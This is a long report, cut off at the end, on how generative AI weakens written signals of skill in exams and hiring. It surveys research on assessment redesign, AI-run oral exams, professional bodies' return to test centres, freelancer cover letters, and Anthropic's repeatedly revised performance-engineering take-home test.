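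An employer could respond to AI by asking for more impressive work. In the model in *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026), this can restore the distinction between strong and weak applicants, but the extra effort may exceed the effort AI saved, leaving people worse off overall even though employers judge everyone correctly. The employer could instead ask for evidence that AI is less able to supply, such as a supervised work trial. However, more capacity for such trials can leave employers knowing less, because a dominant AI company may respond by switching from a product that strong applicants buy to one that helps weaker applicants imitate them. That result depends on a company designing and pricing its product around these tests, so it is more a reason for caution about adding checks than a forecast.

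Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, model the problem from the employer's side. The quality *s* of an applicant's pitch is

*s* = *a* + *e* + *b* + *ε*,

where *a* is effort, *e* is expertise, *b* is the boost from AI and *ε* is noise. The employer sees only *s* and wants to know *e*. In equilibrium all applicants make the same effort, so effort doesn't help to tell them apart. Whether AI makes the employer's judgement better or worse then depends on how the boost varies with expertise, which they measure by the covariance between the two.

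The compressed scores described above come from a special case in which the boost falls by 0.8 points for every extra point of ability. Other patterns give quite different results, even with the same standard deviations of 20 for ability and 5 for noise.

| How the AI boost varies | Reliability |
|---|---|
| The same for everyone | 0.94 |
| Unrelated to ability, with a standard deviation of 10 | 0.76 |
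| Falls by 0.8 points per point of ability | 0.39 |
| Rises by 0.5 points per point of ability | 0.97 |

AI therefore weakens the signal somewhat even when it favours neither strong nor weak applicants, because the employer can't tell who got a large boost. It improves the signal only if it helps experts considerably more than others, or if it makes experts' pitches so much worse that they stand out. Cowgill and colleagues think the second case is unlikely. They also show that the employer's average squared error equals the variance of expertise multiplied by one minus what this report calls reliability. With the numbers above, compression raises the typical error from about 5 points to 16. An employer who ignored the pitches and rated everyone average would have a typical error of 20.

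*Does AI Cheapen Talk?* reports a 2023 experiment with participants from an online platform. The 343 writers pitched either for jobs in data science and consulting or for new businesses in retail and education. Each wrote for both fields but had experience in only one, and drafted each pitch without ChatGPT before having the option of using it to improve the draft. The 801 evaluators had hired or invested in the relevant field. Each read eight pitches, knowing which ones involved ChatGPT, and estimated the chance that the writer had real experience.

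ChatGPT raised the average quality rating slightly, from 2.83 to 2.91 out of 5, and made the ratings more alike. On average, evaluators put the chance of real experience at 45 per cent with or without ChatGPT, but Cowgill and colleagues estimate that ChatGPT made screening errors 4 to 9 per cent larger. Evaluators were also willing to pay about $2 more, on top of $37, for a background check or market research.

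The estimate of 4 to 9 per cent is weaker than it looks. The lower figure measures how uncertain the evaluators were, and the higher one uses the logarithm of their squared errors. The plain average of the squared errors rose only from 0.30 to 0.31, which could easily be chance. An evaluator who answered "50 per cent" every time would have scored 0.25, so the evaluators' accuracy was already poor and had little room to fall. Every ChatGPT pitch was also a second draft, so some of the improvement in quality may have come from revision.

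The evidence that the effect differs between groups is clearer. Among writers from English-speaking countries, ChatGPT helped non-experts more, and evaluators' errors rose by about 19 per cent on the logarithmic measure. Among writers from other countries, it helped experts more, and errors fell by about 16 per cent. Cowgill and colleagues suggest that someone with limited English can direct ChatGPT better in a field whose English vocabulary they know. Newer models probably need less direction, so the pattern may not have lasted.

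Cowgill's more durable suggestion, made in a podcast interview with Benzell and Fradkin also called *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, is to make tasks more open-ended. Many tests have a maximum score that too many people can get close to, so AI lifts weak candidates towards the top while strong ones have little room to improve. A more open-ended task would let experts do even better with AI. This only helps if skill with AI is part of what the employer wants to measure, or at least correlates with it.

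### What each approach costs

Checking test takers misses some hidden help, leads to accusations against honest people, and takes work. A new task costs money to design, and the tester has to recover that money in the years before better AI makes the task obsolete. The new task may also be a poorer measure of what the test is meant to assess, as when examiners replaced numbers with letters to defeat calculators.

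Here is an invented example of how these costs trade off. A course has 1,000 students a year, of whom 300 use forbidden AI help. Each missed case does £100 of harm, each false accusation does £5,000, and checking costs £5 per student. The detector wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of honest students. A new task on which AI doesn't help costs £60,000 to design and lasts three years. It also measures students less well, a loss worth £10 per student.

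| Annual cost | Check, catching 90% | Check, catching 4% | Change the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed help | £3,000 | £28,800 | – |
| False accusations | £17,500 | £17,500 | – |
| Checking | £5,000 | £5,000 | – |
| Design | – | – | £20,000 |
| Lost validity | – | – | £10,000 |
| Total | £25,500 | £51,300 | £30,000 |

With these numbers, the university should check its students if it can catch more than 75 per cent of AI help. Otherwise, it should change the task. Different assumptions can easily reverse this choice. If each missed case did £1,000 of harm, as it might in a test for a medical licence, changing the task would be cheaper even with the better detector. If the detector wrongly flagged one honest student in 10,000, checking would cost just £8,350 with a 90 per cent catch rate.

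The number of students matters because the university pays for the design only once. With 10,000 students, the new task costs £120,000 a year, less than half the £255,000 for checking with the better detector. With 100 students, checking is cheaper even if it catches only 4 per cent. But some new tasks cost more to run. If this one needed an oral exam at £30 per student, its annual cost for 10,000 students would rise to £420,000, and the better detector would be cheaper.

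The least certain number is how long the new task will last. If it lasted one year instead of three, it would cost £70,000 a year and be a worse choice than either detector. *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence* (Ansari, 2026) distinguishes changes that add temporary friction from those that provide assurance about what a student can do. A question that is merely too hard for this year's chatbot adds temporary friction, and a university that relies on such questions may have to pay for a new set every year.

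The table also assumes that the new task makes AI help completely useless. Ansari reviewed 41 research and sector sources and 55 policy documents, mostly from Britain and other English-speaking countries, and found good support for redesign only when it comes with some form of assurance. The inspection game suggests that the two go together because a redesign that halves what a student can gain from AI lets the university deter cheating by checking half as much work. Even a partial redesign can therefore make supervision practical.

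## Which exam tasks still measure the student?

A student can get a finished essay from a chatbot, but will find it harder to get a convincing answer to an unexpected question while an examiner waits. Most redesigned assessments rely on similar differences in how easily students can use AI. Examiners can question students about their own work, watch them write in stages, have them demonstrate a practical skill, or spread a few secure checks over a whole degree.

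| Redesign | What is hard to borrow | How help can still get in |
|---|---|---|
| Live questions about the student's own work | Quick, consistent answers to follow-up questions | A hidden helper speaks through an earpiece |
| Writing in stages | A believable history of notes and drafts | AI writes the history too, if nobody watches |
| Practical demonstration | Physical skill and judgement on the spot | A helper prompts the next step |
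| Checks spread over a degree | Repeated success under supervision | The same trick works at every check |

Practical demonstrations come closest to making AI help irrelevant. A chatbot can tell a student nurse how to take blood, but the student still has to find the vein. The help matters more if the exam also tests whether the student remembers the procedure, because a chatbot could give the steps through an earpiece.

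Writing in stages protects an assessment only if someone sees the student complete them. A student working alone can ask a chatbot for the essay first and then for a plan, annotated sources and a clumsy first draft. Ansari gives the example of a 500-word essay on the psychologist Albert Bandura's social learning theory, which a chatbot can easily write. Also asking for the search strategy, drafts and a reflection makes the work more visible but doesn't establish who did it. Ansari would add a short oral check or some supervised work.

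### Assignments meant to resist AI

Oral checks take staff time, so many lecturers first looked for written assignments that AI could not do. One popular option was "authentic" assessment, which imitates tasks from working life. *Evaluation in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that educators hoped such tasks would draw on experience and unwritten knowledge that a model lacked.

Kofinas, Tsay and Pike (2025), in *The impact of generative AI on academic integrity of authentic assessments*, tested this hope at two British business schools. They chose six assignments, ranging from literature reviews, which they rated low on authenticity, to case studies, which they rated high. Acting as a "mischievous" student, they spent up to 90 minutes per assignment getting ChatGPT 3.5 to write an answer from scratch. Experienced lecturers marked the six answers between 55 and 70, on a scale where the pass mark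 is 40 and a first starts at about 70.

All six answers therefore passed comfortably. The researchers work in business schools, so a student who knew nothing about the subject might have written worse prompts. But ChatGPT 3.5 dates from 2022. Comparable marks for current models are hard to find, though a current model would be very unlikely to do worse.

ChatGPT also revised 18 real students' essays. Two pairs of lecturers marked each essay with and without the revisions. Revision raised the mark of middling essays in nine of 12 comparisons, by two to eight points. It raised the mark of first-class essays in only four of 12 comparisons, and lowered it by ten points in three. This looks like the compression of scores that theory predicts when help favours weaker students. However, the lecturers knew that some of the work involved AI, and Kofinas and colleagues suspect that they marked down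 essays that seemed too perfect.

The experiment is less informative about whether authenticity helps markers to spot AI. The four pairs of lecturers identified between 33 and 86 per cent of the samples correctly, with "unsure" counted as a wrong answer. One pair that scored 33 per cent got all seven samples right from one of the two most authentic assignments and answered "unsure" to the other 14 samples. On the other highly authentic assignment, at the other university, only one of 14 answers was right. Authenticity had no consistent effect, and six assignments are too few to detect a small effect.

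Other lecturers rely on personal writing. *Teaching Intro AI When the Tools Can Do the Homework* (2026) describes an introductory AI course that dropped its two exams and gave more weight to projects, some of them reflective. It argues that a model can imitate a first-person account of a student's own work "but not honestly supply" one. That is true, but the grader sees only the words. *What are we going to do about marking now?* points to a 2024 video series in which AI produced a reflective journal that reads as a personal account. The introductory course gave credit simply for handing in a reflection. This suits writing meant to help students learn, but the credit doesn't show that the student reflected.

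Assignments about local data or last week's class fail because students can paste the data or their notes into a chatbot. Ansari cites Gonsalves, who argues instead that AI struggles with practical context and personal interpretation, but that argument relies on evidence from 2023.

Programming teachers faced this problem early. *AI Can Do Your Homework. Now What?* (2026), the report of an online workshop on computing courses, records one participant's view that AI-resistant programming assignments are no longer possible. Another thought that teachers should ask whether a student gains anything by consulting AI. That question is close to the definition of irrelevance, and it helps teachers recognise a suitable task but not write one.

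A teacher could instead start everyone at the AI's score. *Toward AI-Resilient Assessment in Computer Science Courses in an AI-Native World* (2026) proposes this for a Rice University assignment on Bloom filters, which store a set in very little memory but sometimes report that an item is in the set when it isn't. The teacher declares an AI baseline and works out the best trade-offs it achieves. A student who only matches them gets the baseline grade and has to find a better trade-off to earn more, so nobody needs to know who used AI. But a student with a stronger model than the teacher's could get credit for the difference, so the teacher has to keep the baseline up to date.

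### An oral exam conducted by AI

At New York University's Stern School of Business, undergraduates learning to manage AI products handed in clear, well-argued analyses of their projects, but many could not explain a single decision when their teachers questioned them in class. In *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI*, Ipeirotis and Rizakos (2026) say this happened too consistently to be explained by nerves, though they give no figures. It persuaded them to make the final exam oral. They had AI conduct and grade the exam because human examiners are too expensive for most large courses.

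Students took the exam at home at any time in a nine-day window. A voice agent first checked the student's identity. Another agent, which had a summary of the student's project, then asked about the project's goals, data, modelling decisions, evaluation and possible failures. The exam ended with a discussion of a business case from the course. The agents improvised questions to follow up on the student's answers, so students could not memorize a script.

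A student could still rehearse until they can answer any follow-up question, but Ipeirotis and Rizakos count that as having learned the material. This is a good reply if the exam is supposed to measure understanding, but a weaker one if the university also wants to know who did the project, because a student could have AI build the project and then study it.

Claude, Gemini and GPT-5 each read the transcript and gave marks from 0 to 4 on five criteria: framing the problem, metrics and economics, risk and ethics, experimentation, and communication. They had to quote the student's words to support each mark. Each model then read the other two models' marks and reasons, with the names hidden, and could revise its own marks. Finally, a Claude model combined everything into a mark out of 20.

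| | Fall 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Students examined | 36 | 37 |
| Average length | 22 minutes | 30 minutes |
| All three models gave the same mark, before and after revising | 29%, 74% | 49%, 86% |
| Krippendorff's alpha, before and after revising | 0.52, 0.86 | 0.65, 0.90 |
| Grading cost per exam | $0.29 | $0.96 |
| Students who answered the survey | 30 | 32 |
| Agreed that it tested their actual understanding | 70% | 66% |
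| Found it more stressful than written exams | 83% | 63% |
| Would prefer an oral exam by AI | 13% | 25% |
| Would prefer a written exam | 57% | 53% |

Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement among graders, after allowing for the agreement they would reach by guessing:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance).

An alpha of 0.52 means that the models' marks differed about half as much as they would have by chance. By convention, 0.80 counts as good agreement, and the models passed that level only after reading one another's marks. Their marks may have converged because of the evidence they exchanged, as Ipeirotis and Rizakos believe, or because each model moved its marks towards the middle. The earlier, lower figures are therefore the better guide to how well three independent graders agree.

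Most of the disagreement came from Gemini giving higher marks. In the fall, its initial marks were on average 3.3 points out of 20 higher than Claude's, and revision cut the difference to 1.1. Claude's and GPT-5's final marks were almost identical. In the spring, a rule that sends an exam to a person when the models' marks remain too far apart would have flagged one exam in 37, but that rule can't catch a mistake that all three models share.

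The evidence that the marks are correct is weaker. The instructor and a teaching assistant graded all 36 fall exams themselves. The instructor's marks were closest to Gemini's, but after reading the quotations that the stricter models had chosen, the instructor accepted most of their deductions. This comparison was informal, and a blind one would be more convincing. The change in scores on experimentation is more encouraging. Students in the fall averaged only 1.94 out of 4 on this topic, which the instructors realised they had rushed. They gave it more time in the spring, and the average rose to 2.70. An exam that measured what students knew would show this pattern, although the spring students were different and several features of the exam had also changed.

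Besides the grading, the university paid $99 a month for a voice subscription. Ipeirotis and Rizakos estimate that once a course used up the subscription's allowance, a 30-minute exam would cost about $3.40. Examining 1,000 students would then cost about $3,400, compared with about $25,000 if two human examiners assessed each student. Ipeirotis and Rizakos took four to eight hours to write a new exam.

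Some of the students' stress probably came from faults in the software. In the fall, 31 per cent of the agent's questioning turns contained more than one question, and a program that made it ask again cut this to 11 per cent. The agent also interrupted students with "Are you there?" while they were thinking. It spoke in a clone of a professor's voice, which students found aggressive, until the researchers replaced it. When told to choose a business case at random, it picked the property company Zillow in six of the first seven exams, so early students could have told later ones what to prepare. The researchers now draw the case at random in ordinary code.

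The share of students who considered the agent a fair evaluator rose from 33 to 56 per cent after these repairs. Some still objected that adaptive questions made the exam harder for some people than for others. Only two students, both in the fall, asked for a new grade, and neither got one.

Ipeirotis and Rizakos call their paper a field report, not a controlled study. It covers two groups of students on one course, and nobody tested how much hidden help would have raised their marks. The exam at Stern made it less useful for students to submit a project they had not done themselves, but it still relied on observation to deter hidden help, which was part of the reason students had to record themselves with a webcam and microphone. The researchers accept that a fluent student who repeated answers from a headset would probably escape notice. The University of Sydney's *Town Hall April 2025*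 (2025) summarises a staff meeting that included a demonstration of AI transcribing and assisting in online oral exams, so live help of this kind is already feasible.

### Where in a degree to check

A university that can run only a limited number of secure checks has to decide where to put them. Lodge and colleagues, in guidance for the Australian regulator TEQSA, describe three options. A university can plan its checks across the whole degree, put at least one in every unit (a single subject or module), or combine the two.

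| Route | Main attraction | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Whole degree | Fewer secure tasks, which together cover what a graduate should be able to do | Costly to introduce and coordinate; staff may resist losing control of their units; students may have less choice and find it harder to transfer; few successful examples in flexible degrees |
| Every unit | Quick to introduce, and each unit has its own evidence | Relies on the security of dozens of tasks and the skill of every coordinator; heavy workload; can miss abilities that span several units |
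| Mixture | Can begin with the most important parts of the degree | Important outcomes may lack a proper check; rules vary between units and are hard to explain; staff need both sets of skills |

Where every unit has a secure task, Lodge and colleagues expect it to be a hurdle, meaning that students must pass it to pass the unit. The more hurdles a degree has, the more competent students will fail at least one because of a bad day. Suppose a competent student has a 2 per cent chance of failing each hurdle, and the failures are independent. In a degree with 24 hurdles, one per unit, 38 per cent of competent students would fail at least one, compared with 8 per cent in a degree with four. Most of them would pass a resit, but each resit needs another supervised session.

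Four required checks may also be enough to stop a student who has learned nothing. If the student has a 30 per cent chance of cheating past each one, the chance of getting past all four is less than 1 per cent. This assumes that cheating past one check doesn't make it easier to cheat past the next, as it might for a student with a well-hidden earpiece. A few careful checks of different types therefore seem a better use of money than many similar ones. They also suit medicine or engineering better than a degree in which students choose most of their units, because the university has to know in advance which checks everyone will take.

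### Secured and open assessment

The University of Sydney has built its policy around this idea. As it announced beforehand (University of Sydney, 2024), it began allowing AI by default in early 2025, except in exams and tests or where teaching staff decided otherwise. In the second semester, it moved to a "two-lane approach", which separates secured assessments from open ones.

Under *The Sydney Assessment Framework*, from the University of Sydney, a secured assessment takes place in person, with a supervisor who can restrict devices, including smart glasses, rings and earpieces. The examiner can still allow AI. An open assessment is mainly meant to help students learn, and staff cannot ban or restrict AI in it. Because supervision is difficult, costly and intrusive, the university wants to plan secured assessments at important points in a degree instead of leaving them to individual units.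 In 2024 it held about 1,900 exams and 460 tests, with some 287,000 sittings in total, and students submitted over 2.2 million pieces of assessment.

One project can use both lanes. A student might prepare a presentation with AI (the open assessment) and then answer questions about it in person (the secured one). This lets the student work as a professional would, while the examiner gets separate evidence of what the student understands.

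The open lane drops rules that nobody can enforce. *Why banning the banning of AI in assessment* argues that universities that keep them may lose the trust of employers and eventually students. Curtis, a critic whose argument Ansari summarises, thinks that universities also need a middle lane that permits limited AI use. He would enforce the limits with several kinds of evidence, including imperfect detectors. But at one British business school, 74 per cent of students did not complete even a compulsory declaration of AI use on their coursework cover sheet. Without a separate check, a middle lane would have the same weakness as the traffic lights at Leeds.

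Ansari also describes a course in which many more students failed after the exam moved from home to a supervised room. The course had 1,066 students over five years. From 2021 to 2024 they took the exam at home, with AI allowed, and between 2.1 and 5.7 per cent failed each year. In 2025 the exam was supervised, with the same content, grading and examiner, and 18.4 per cent failed. AI can't be the whole explanation, because the failure rate was already low in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Students at home may also have had notes, help from friends or more time. The researchers who studied the course mention other differences between the years and don't claim that supervision caused the rise.

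There is better evidence that work done with AI can be a poor guide to what a student can do without it. Ansari cites a randomised trial of nearly 1,000 secondary-school pupils in Türkiye. Pupils given GPT-4 without any guidance did 48 per cent better on practice problems than pupils who practised without AI, but about 17 per cent worse on an exam without AI in the same session. Pupils given a version designed as a tutor did even better on the practice problems, and did no worse on the exam than those who had practised without AI.

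### Back to the test centre

Professional and admissions bodies have fewer options than universities. They examine people they have never taught, usually on one occasion, so they can't watch work develop over a term. Two large bodies that moved their exams online during the Covid-19 pandemic have now brought most candidates back to test centres.

The Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA), which has more than 500,000 students worldwide, has held its scheduled exams in centres since March 2026, except in countries where it has no centres. ACCA's *FAQs on the limited availability of remote exams* attributes the change to "concerns around the ongoing security of remote exams" as technology evolves, and does not mention AI. But The Hans India's *ACCA Ends Online Exams Over AI Cheating Concerns* reports that ACCA's chief executive, Helen Brand, told the Financial Times that cheating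 systems were advancing faster than safeguards. Scottish Financial News' *ACCA abandons remote exams as AI cheating outpaces safeguards* adds that she had AI particularly in mind.

The Law School Admission Council made a similar change in August 2026, when it moved the LSAT, an entrance exam for law schools, to in-person testing. ABA Journal's *LSAT moves to in-person testing in August after China cheating scandal* links the change to businesses that sold help with cheating on the remote test in mainland China. The older problems of stolen questions and people answering for others seem to have mattered more here than chatbots.

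Susan Krinsky, in *Evolving How We Deliver the LSAT to Increase Test Security*, gives the Council's reasons. Remote candidates made up about 40 per cent of the total but accounted for most "score holds", in which the Council delays a result while it checks for misconduct, so they were at least one and a half times as likely as candidates in centres to have a score held. Remote candidates may cheat more, or remote monitoring may just produce more false alarms. In either case, testing in centres should reduce the delays. Krinsky adds that most of the candidates who couldn't finish because of technical or supervision problems were also testing remotely.

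Neither body changed its questions to deal with AI, so both rely on keeping chatbots out of the room. Krinsky concedes that test centres are "not a panacea". Ms. JD's *No Room for Flexibility*, an essay critical of the LSAT's move, quotes a test-security executive who says cheating rings photograph in-person exams too, using hidden cameras. Still, it's easier for a supervisor to search a room than a stranger's home through a webcam. Ansari finds little peer-reviewed evidence that remote supervision detects misconduct.

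### Access, cost and narrow tests

In-person exams are hardest on people who live far from an exam centre. PQ Magazine's *Remote exams U-turn* reports complaints that ACCA had one centre in Northern Ireland and none in Devon and Cornwall, and that one student faced a 280-mile round trip. Some people planned to watch whether pass rates fell after the move to in-person exams. If pass rates did fall, it would be hard to tell how much of the drop was due to less cheating and how much to candidates being tired from travel.

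The LSAT still allows remote testing for people who live more than 180 miles from a centre and for some with medical needs. These candidates could still cheat, but there are far fewer of them, so the Council can watch each one more closely, and it promises stricter security and live human supervision. ACCA does not allow remote testing for disability where it has centres, but it offers extra support at those centres.

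*The off-ramp* argues that Sydney's approach will set back inclusive education, because only secured assessments will count as proof that students deserve their degrees. Oral exams can also penalise students who stammer, think slowly or are working in a second language. One student at Stern wrote of the difficulty of "articulating my thoughts under pressure in English", although some students with anxiety found the AI examiner less stressful than their usual exams. Marks lost to slow speech make a product management exam less valid for those students. Ansari suggests giving such a student a supervised written scenario or a live walkthrough that tests the same reasoning. This gives the examiner comparable evidence, but somebody has to design the alternative and make sure it's equally difficult.

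Supervision is also expensive. The LSAT's organisers planned for more than 32,000 places in August 2026, although only 26,559 people took the test in August 2025, 39 per cent of them remotely. Universities can limit the cost by supervising fewer tasks, as Sydney intends, and no longer trying to police the rest. AI examiners could reduce it further, but at Stern they saved money partly by letting students sit the exam at home, where hidden help is hardest to rule out.

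Lodge and colleagues worry that staff will fall back on timed written exams because these are familiar and easy to secure. Such exams leave out much of what a degree is for and can worsen existing inequalities. Secured assessments can take other forms, and Sydney's list includes clinical exams, laboratory work, placements and conversations about a realistic scenario. A dissertation is harder to secure because it takes months. An examiner can question the student afterwards and learn whether they understand the argument, but not whether they could have sustained that much work without AI.

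## What happened when employers redesigned hiring tests?

An employer has a few hours to judge an applicant, while a university has years, and the employer often starts with something the applicant wrote at home. A letter written for a specific job used to be a useful sign of ability because it took effort and, as in Spence's account of qualifications, may have taken able workers less effort. Freelancer.com, a website where employers hire people for small online jobs, kept records detailed enough to measure how useful that sign was before and after ChatGPT.

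### What a tailored application was worth

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied about 61,000 coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, posted on Freelancer.com between January 2021 and July 2024. The jobs attracted 2.7 million applications from 212,000 workers. Each application had a price, called a bid, and a short written proposal. The website logs clicks, so the researchers could estimate how long a worker spent reading the job and writing the proposal.

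To measure tailoring, they had a Llama model answer nine questions about each proposal, with 0 for poor, 1 for adequate and 2 for good. Five questions concern the particular job, such as whether the worker has read the details and understands the goal. The other four cover general qualities, such as relevant experience and clear English. If *C* is the total for the first five and *G* the total for the other four,

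tailoring = (18/28) × (2*C* + *G*),

which runs from 0 to 18. If a proposal is almost identical to another by the same worker, *C* is set to zero. A flawless letter that a worker pastes into every application therefore scores about 5. On a small sample, the model's scores differed from a person's no more than two people's scores differed from each other.

The researchers then used employers' hiring choices to estimate how much they valued tailoring, controlling for the bid, the worker's reputation and country, and how quickly the worker responded. Before ChatGPT, one standard deviation of extra tailoring raised a worker's chance of being hired as much as cutting the bid by $25.67. By the spring of 2024, it was worth only $14.85. The value of each point of tailoring fell by an even larger share, because tailoring varied more by then and a standard deviation covered more points.

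| | Before ChatGPT | After 26 March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average tailoring score | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Average time spent on a proposal | 1.5 minutes | 1.1 minutes |
| Value to employers of one standard deviation | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Value to employers of one point | about $9 | about $3 |
| Change in the chance of a five-star result per point | +1.7 percentage points | none |

The last row helps to explain why employers lost interest. Before ChatGPT, workers who spent longer on a proposal tailored it more, and those who tailored more were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating if hired. In the later period, tailoring no longer predicted a good result. That estimate comes from only 1,659 hires, but it is precise enough to rule out a link even a third as strong as the old one. The time a worker spent still predicted a good result almost as well as before, but employers could no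 longer see it in the proposal.

Tailoring scores were more spread out in 2024 than before ChatGPT, so an employer could still tell a tailored proposal from a generic one, but this difference was only weakly related to how well the applicant would do the job. Proposals from the website's own AI writing tool averaged 11.9 points, a score few people had reached by themselves. The ones that took longer were less tailored, presumably because people spent the extra time changing a draft that already matched the advertisement closely.

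Galdin and Silbert also estimated how hiring would change if written proposals gave no information. They modelled the market as it was before ChatGPT, then removed the proposals and let workers compete on price and reputation. In the model, employers hired the ablest fifth of workers 19 per cent less often and the least able fifth 14 per cent more often. Average pay fell by 5 per cent. This is partly because abler workers tend to want more money, so they lose out when employers have little information besides price.

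These two figures describe an extreme case, since real employers still put some value on tailoring in 2024. They also depend on how the model defines ability. Nobody tested the workers, so the model estimates their ability from their bids and the effort they put into proposals, assuming that more able people find it easier to put in effort. The fall in what employers would pay for tailoring doesn't depend on that assumption, so it is a more reliable result.

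### When employers rely on reputation instead

Comparing two periods can pick up other changes, such as a shift in the kinds of job people post. To reduce this problem in part of their study, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, compared how workers with and without access to the website's AI writing tool fared before and after its launch in April 2023. Only workers on certain paid plans got the tool, and employers couldn't see who had used it. The comparison used 5 million cover letters for more than 100,000 jobs in web programming and internet marketing.

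They measured tailoring more simply, by counting the distinctive words a letter shared with the advertisement. Using the tool raised tailoring by 1.36 standard deviations. It also seemed to raise the chance that an employer would contact the worker by 3.6 percentage points, from a base of 7 per cent, though this estimate is less certain and the effect faded after two months. The best writers gained half as much tailoring as the weakest, so the tool narrowed the gap between them.

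After the tool launched, the correlation between tailoring and being contacted fell by 51 per cent, and the correlation between tailoring and getting an offer fell by 79 per cent. These declines can't be attributed entirely to the tool, because GPT-4 had come out a month earlier and anyone could use it to write a letter. Still, two teams using different measures of tailoring found similar declines.

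Most workers who used the tool submitted its draft with little or no change. Letters that workers spent longer editing were more likely to win an offer. The extra effort may have helped, but people probably also edit more when they want a job more or think they have a good chance of getting it.

Employers responded by giving slightly more weight to the website's score for past work, whose correlation with being contacted rose by 5 per cent. AI can't easily fake a work history, but newcomers don't have one, and more than four-fifths of the workers in Galdin and Silbert's later sample had never won a job on the site. Galdin and Silbert estimate that reputation and the other visible facts about a worker account for only about 3 per cent of the differences in ability. An employer who relies on reputation because letters are no longer informative therefore shuts out newcomers and learns little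 about workers' ability.

Even before AI, a cover letter was only indirect evidence of how well a programmer would do the job, because the job doesn't involve writing cover letters. An employer can instead give applicants a piece of the job to do, which works as long as their AI can't do it for them.

### A take-home test that allowed AI

In late 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was short of performance engineers, who make programs run faster on the specialised chips used for AI. A post on Twitter attracted more promising candidates than the company could interview. *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations*, which Anthropic published in January 2026, describes the test that Hume wrote to choose among them and how successive Claude models forced him to replace it.

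Hume spent two weeks designing the first version of the test, which gave applicants four hours. Anthropic normally asks people to do take-home tests without AI, but Hume allowed it because engineers would have AI at work and he expected a long problem to be hard for a model to finish alone.

Applicants received a slow program for a simulated chip and had to make it finish in fewer clock cycles, the chip's basic steps. The original program did one thing at a time, although the chip could do many at once. *I tried Anthropic's Performance Takehome* (2026) lists what the chip can do in each cycle in the version Anthropic later released: 12 calculations on single numbers, six on groups of eight numbers, two reads from memory, two writes and one operation that controls what the program does next. That allows 60 calculations per cycle, so a program that does them one by one leaves nearly all of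 that capacity unused.

Several features made the score informative. No single clever idea decided the result, even strong applicants could not finish all the work, and scores were widely spread. The task, which involved moving many items through a branching tree of values, required no knowledge of AI. Hume also hid a bug in the first version, so applicants had to investigate the program before they could improve it.

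About 1,000 people took the test over the next year and a half, and it helped Anthropic hire most of its performance engineering team. The two weeks spent designing it came to about five minutes per applicant. The test was especially useful for applicants without much experience to show. Several of the team's best engineers came straight from undergraduate degrees, and Anthropic might have passed them over based on their CVs alone.

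By May 2025, more than half of the applicants would have scored higher by giving the whole task to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Opus 4 then beat almost everyone within the four-hour limit. The test could still identify the few people who were better than the model, as the theory of an AI-alone ceiling predicts, but it could no longer rank the rest.

The first fix was easy because the test problem left so much room for further work. Hume had Opus 4 work on the problem and started version 2 at the point where the model began to struggle. He also cleaned up the starter code, added new features to the chip and removed a part that Claude had already solved. He cut the time to two hours because finding a free four-hour slot was delaying applications by weeks. The new version gave more weight to clever ideas and less to debugging and writing a lot of code.

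Version 2 lasted several months. Then Hume watched Claude Opus 4.5 reach the pass mark in under an hour. It stopped there, concluding, as most people do, that the chip's limited access to memory made further progress impossible.

Some arithmetic suggests why. On the website where people now compete on the released test, 256 items go through the tree for 16 rounds. If every step needs its own memory read, the program makes 4,096 reads, and at two reads per cycle it needs at least 2,048 cycles. Beating that requires noticing that some reads are unnecessary, for instance because many items pass through the same few values near the top of the tree.

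When Hume told Opus 4.5 what score was possible, it found a trick of this kind. Within two hours it had matched the best result any applicant had achieved in that time, and that applicant had relied heavily on Claude 4. The hint makes this comparison unfair, but in a more rigorous trial on Anthropic's own software, Opus 4.5 beat the human results within two hours.

### Two fixes that Hume rejected

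Some colleagues wanted to ban AI, but nobody would have been watching the applicants to enforce the ban. Hume's deeper objection was that Anthropic still needed human engineers even though they all had Claude, so there should be some task on which a good engineer with Claude could stand out.

Others proposed passing only applicants who did much better than Claude could alone. This resembles the Rice University assignment that starts every student at the AI's score, but those students presumably have more than two hours. Hume's applicants usually spent half their time understanding the problem. By then Claude would be well ahead of them, and they would spend the rest of the test trying to work out what it had done, so they might do best by leaving the work to Claude.

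The obvious alternative was to test the work performance engineers now do, but that work is hard to mark objectively, and an outsider can't do much of it without first learning a lot about the company's systems. According to Hume, it is mostly difficult debugging, designing systems, checking that they work correctly and simplifying Claude's code.

### Realistic problems and strange ones

Hume first tried another problem from his own work, swapping the rows and columns of a block of data without causing "bank conflicts". A chip's memory has several banks that can each handle only one request at a time, so a program slows down when it sends several requests to the same bank at once. With Claude's help, he built the new test in less than a day.

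Claude Opus 4.5 found an approach he had not considered, rearranging the entire calculation so that the data could stay where they were. This wouldn't have worked in the real case, so he changed the problem to prevent it. Claude then fell short of the best solution, and the test looked ready. But when he gave Claude more time to think, it solved that version too. He later thought the problem was a poor choice, because engineers have struggled with bank conflicts on many kinds of chip, and Claude had probably learned from much of what they wrote.

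This result is a problem for anyone who wants a realistic test. People often write about problems that come up often at work, so a model's training data is likely to include them. "Authentic" assignments at universities failed in the same way, although against a much weaker model.

Hume therefore gave up on realism in version 3 and took the idea for it from a series of computer games in which players write programs with a few odd instructions. In one game, a chip can hold about ten instructions and one or two stored values. A player who runs out of storage has to keep information elsewhere, such as in the program's position. If the program waits at line 3 when a light is off and at line 7 when it is on, the line number records the state of the light.

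Applicants now solve several puzzles of this type, using as few instructions as possible. Opus 4.5 failed the first puzzle Hume wrote, which he considered medium-hard. He then wrote more and checked that colleagues less familiar with the puzzles than he was could still beat the model. Using several separate puzzles should also reduce the role of luck.

AI help still matters somewhat on version 3. The test comes without debugging tools, and an applicant can either add a few lines to print what the program is doing or have a model build a proper debugger in minutes. Hume counts this choice as part of what he is testing. All applicants are allowed to use AI, and when the test was new, AI didn't supply the answer.

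He was "reasonably happy" with the result but sad to lose the realism. The puzzles measure how well someone reasons about a strange machine, which is only part of what a performance engineer needs. Unlike the first version, they don't show whether the applicant can find their way around a large program.

### How far later models have got

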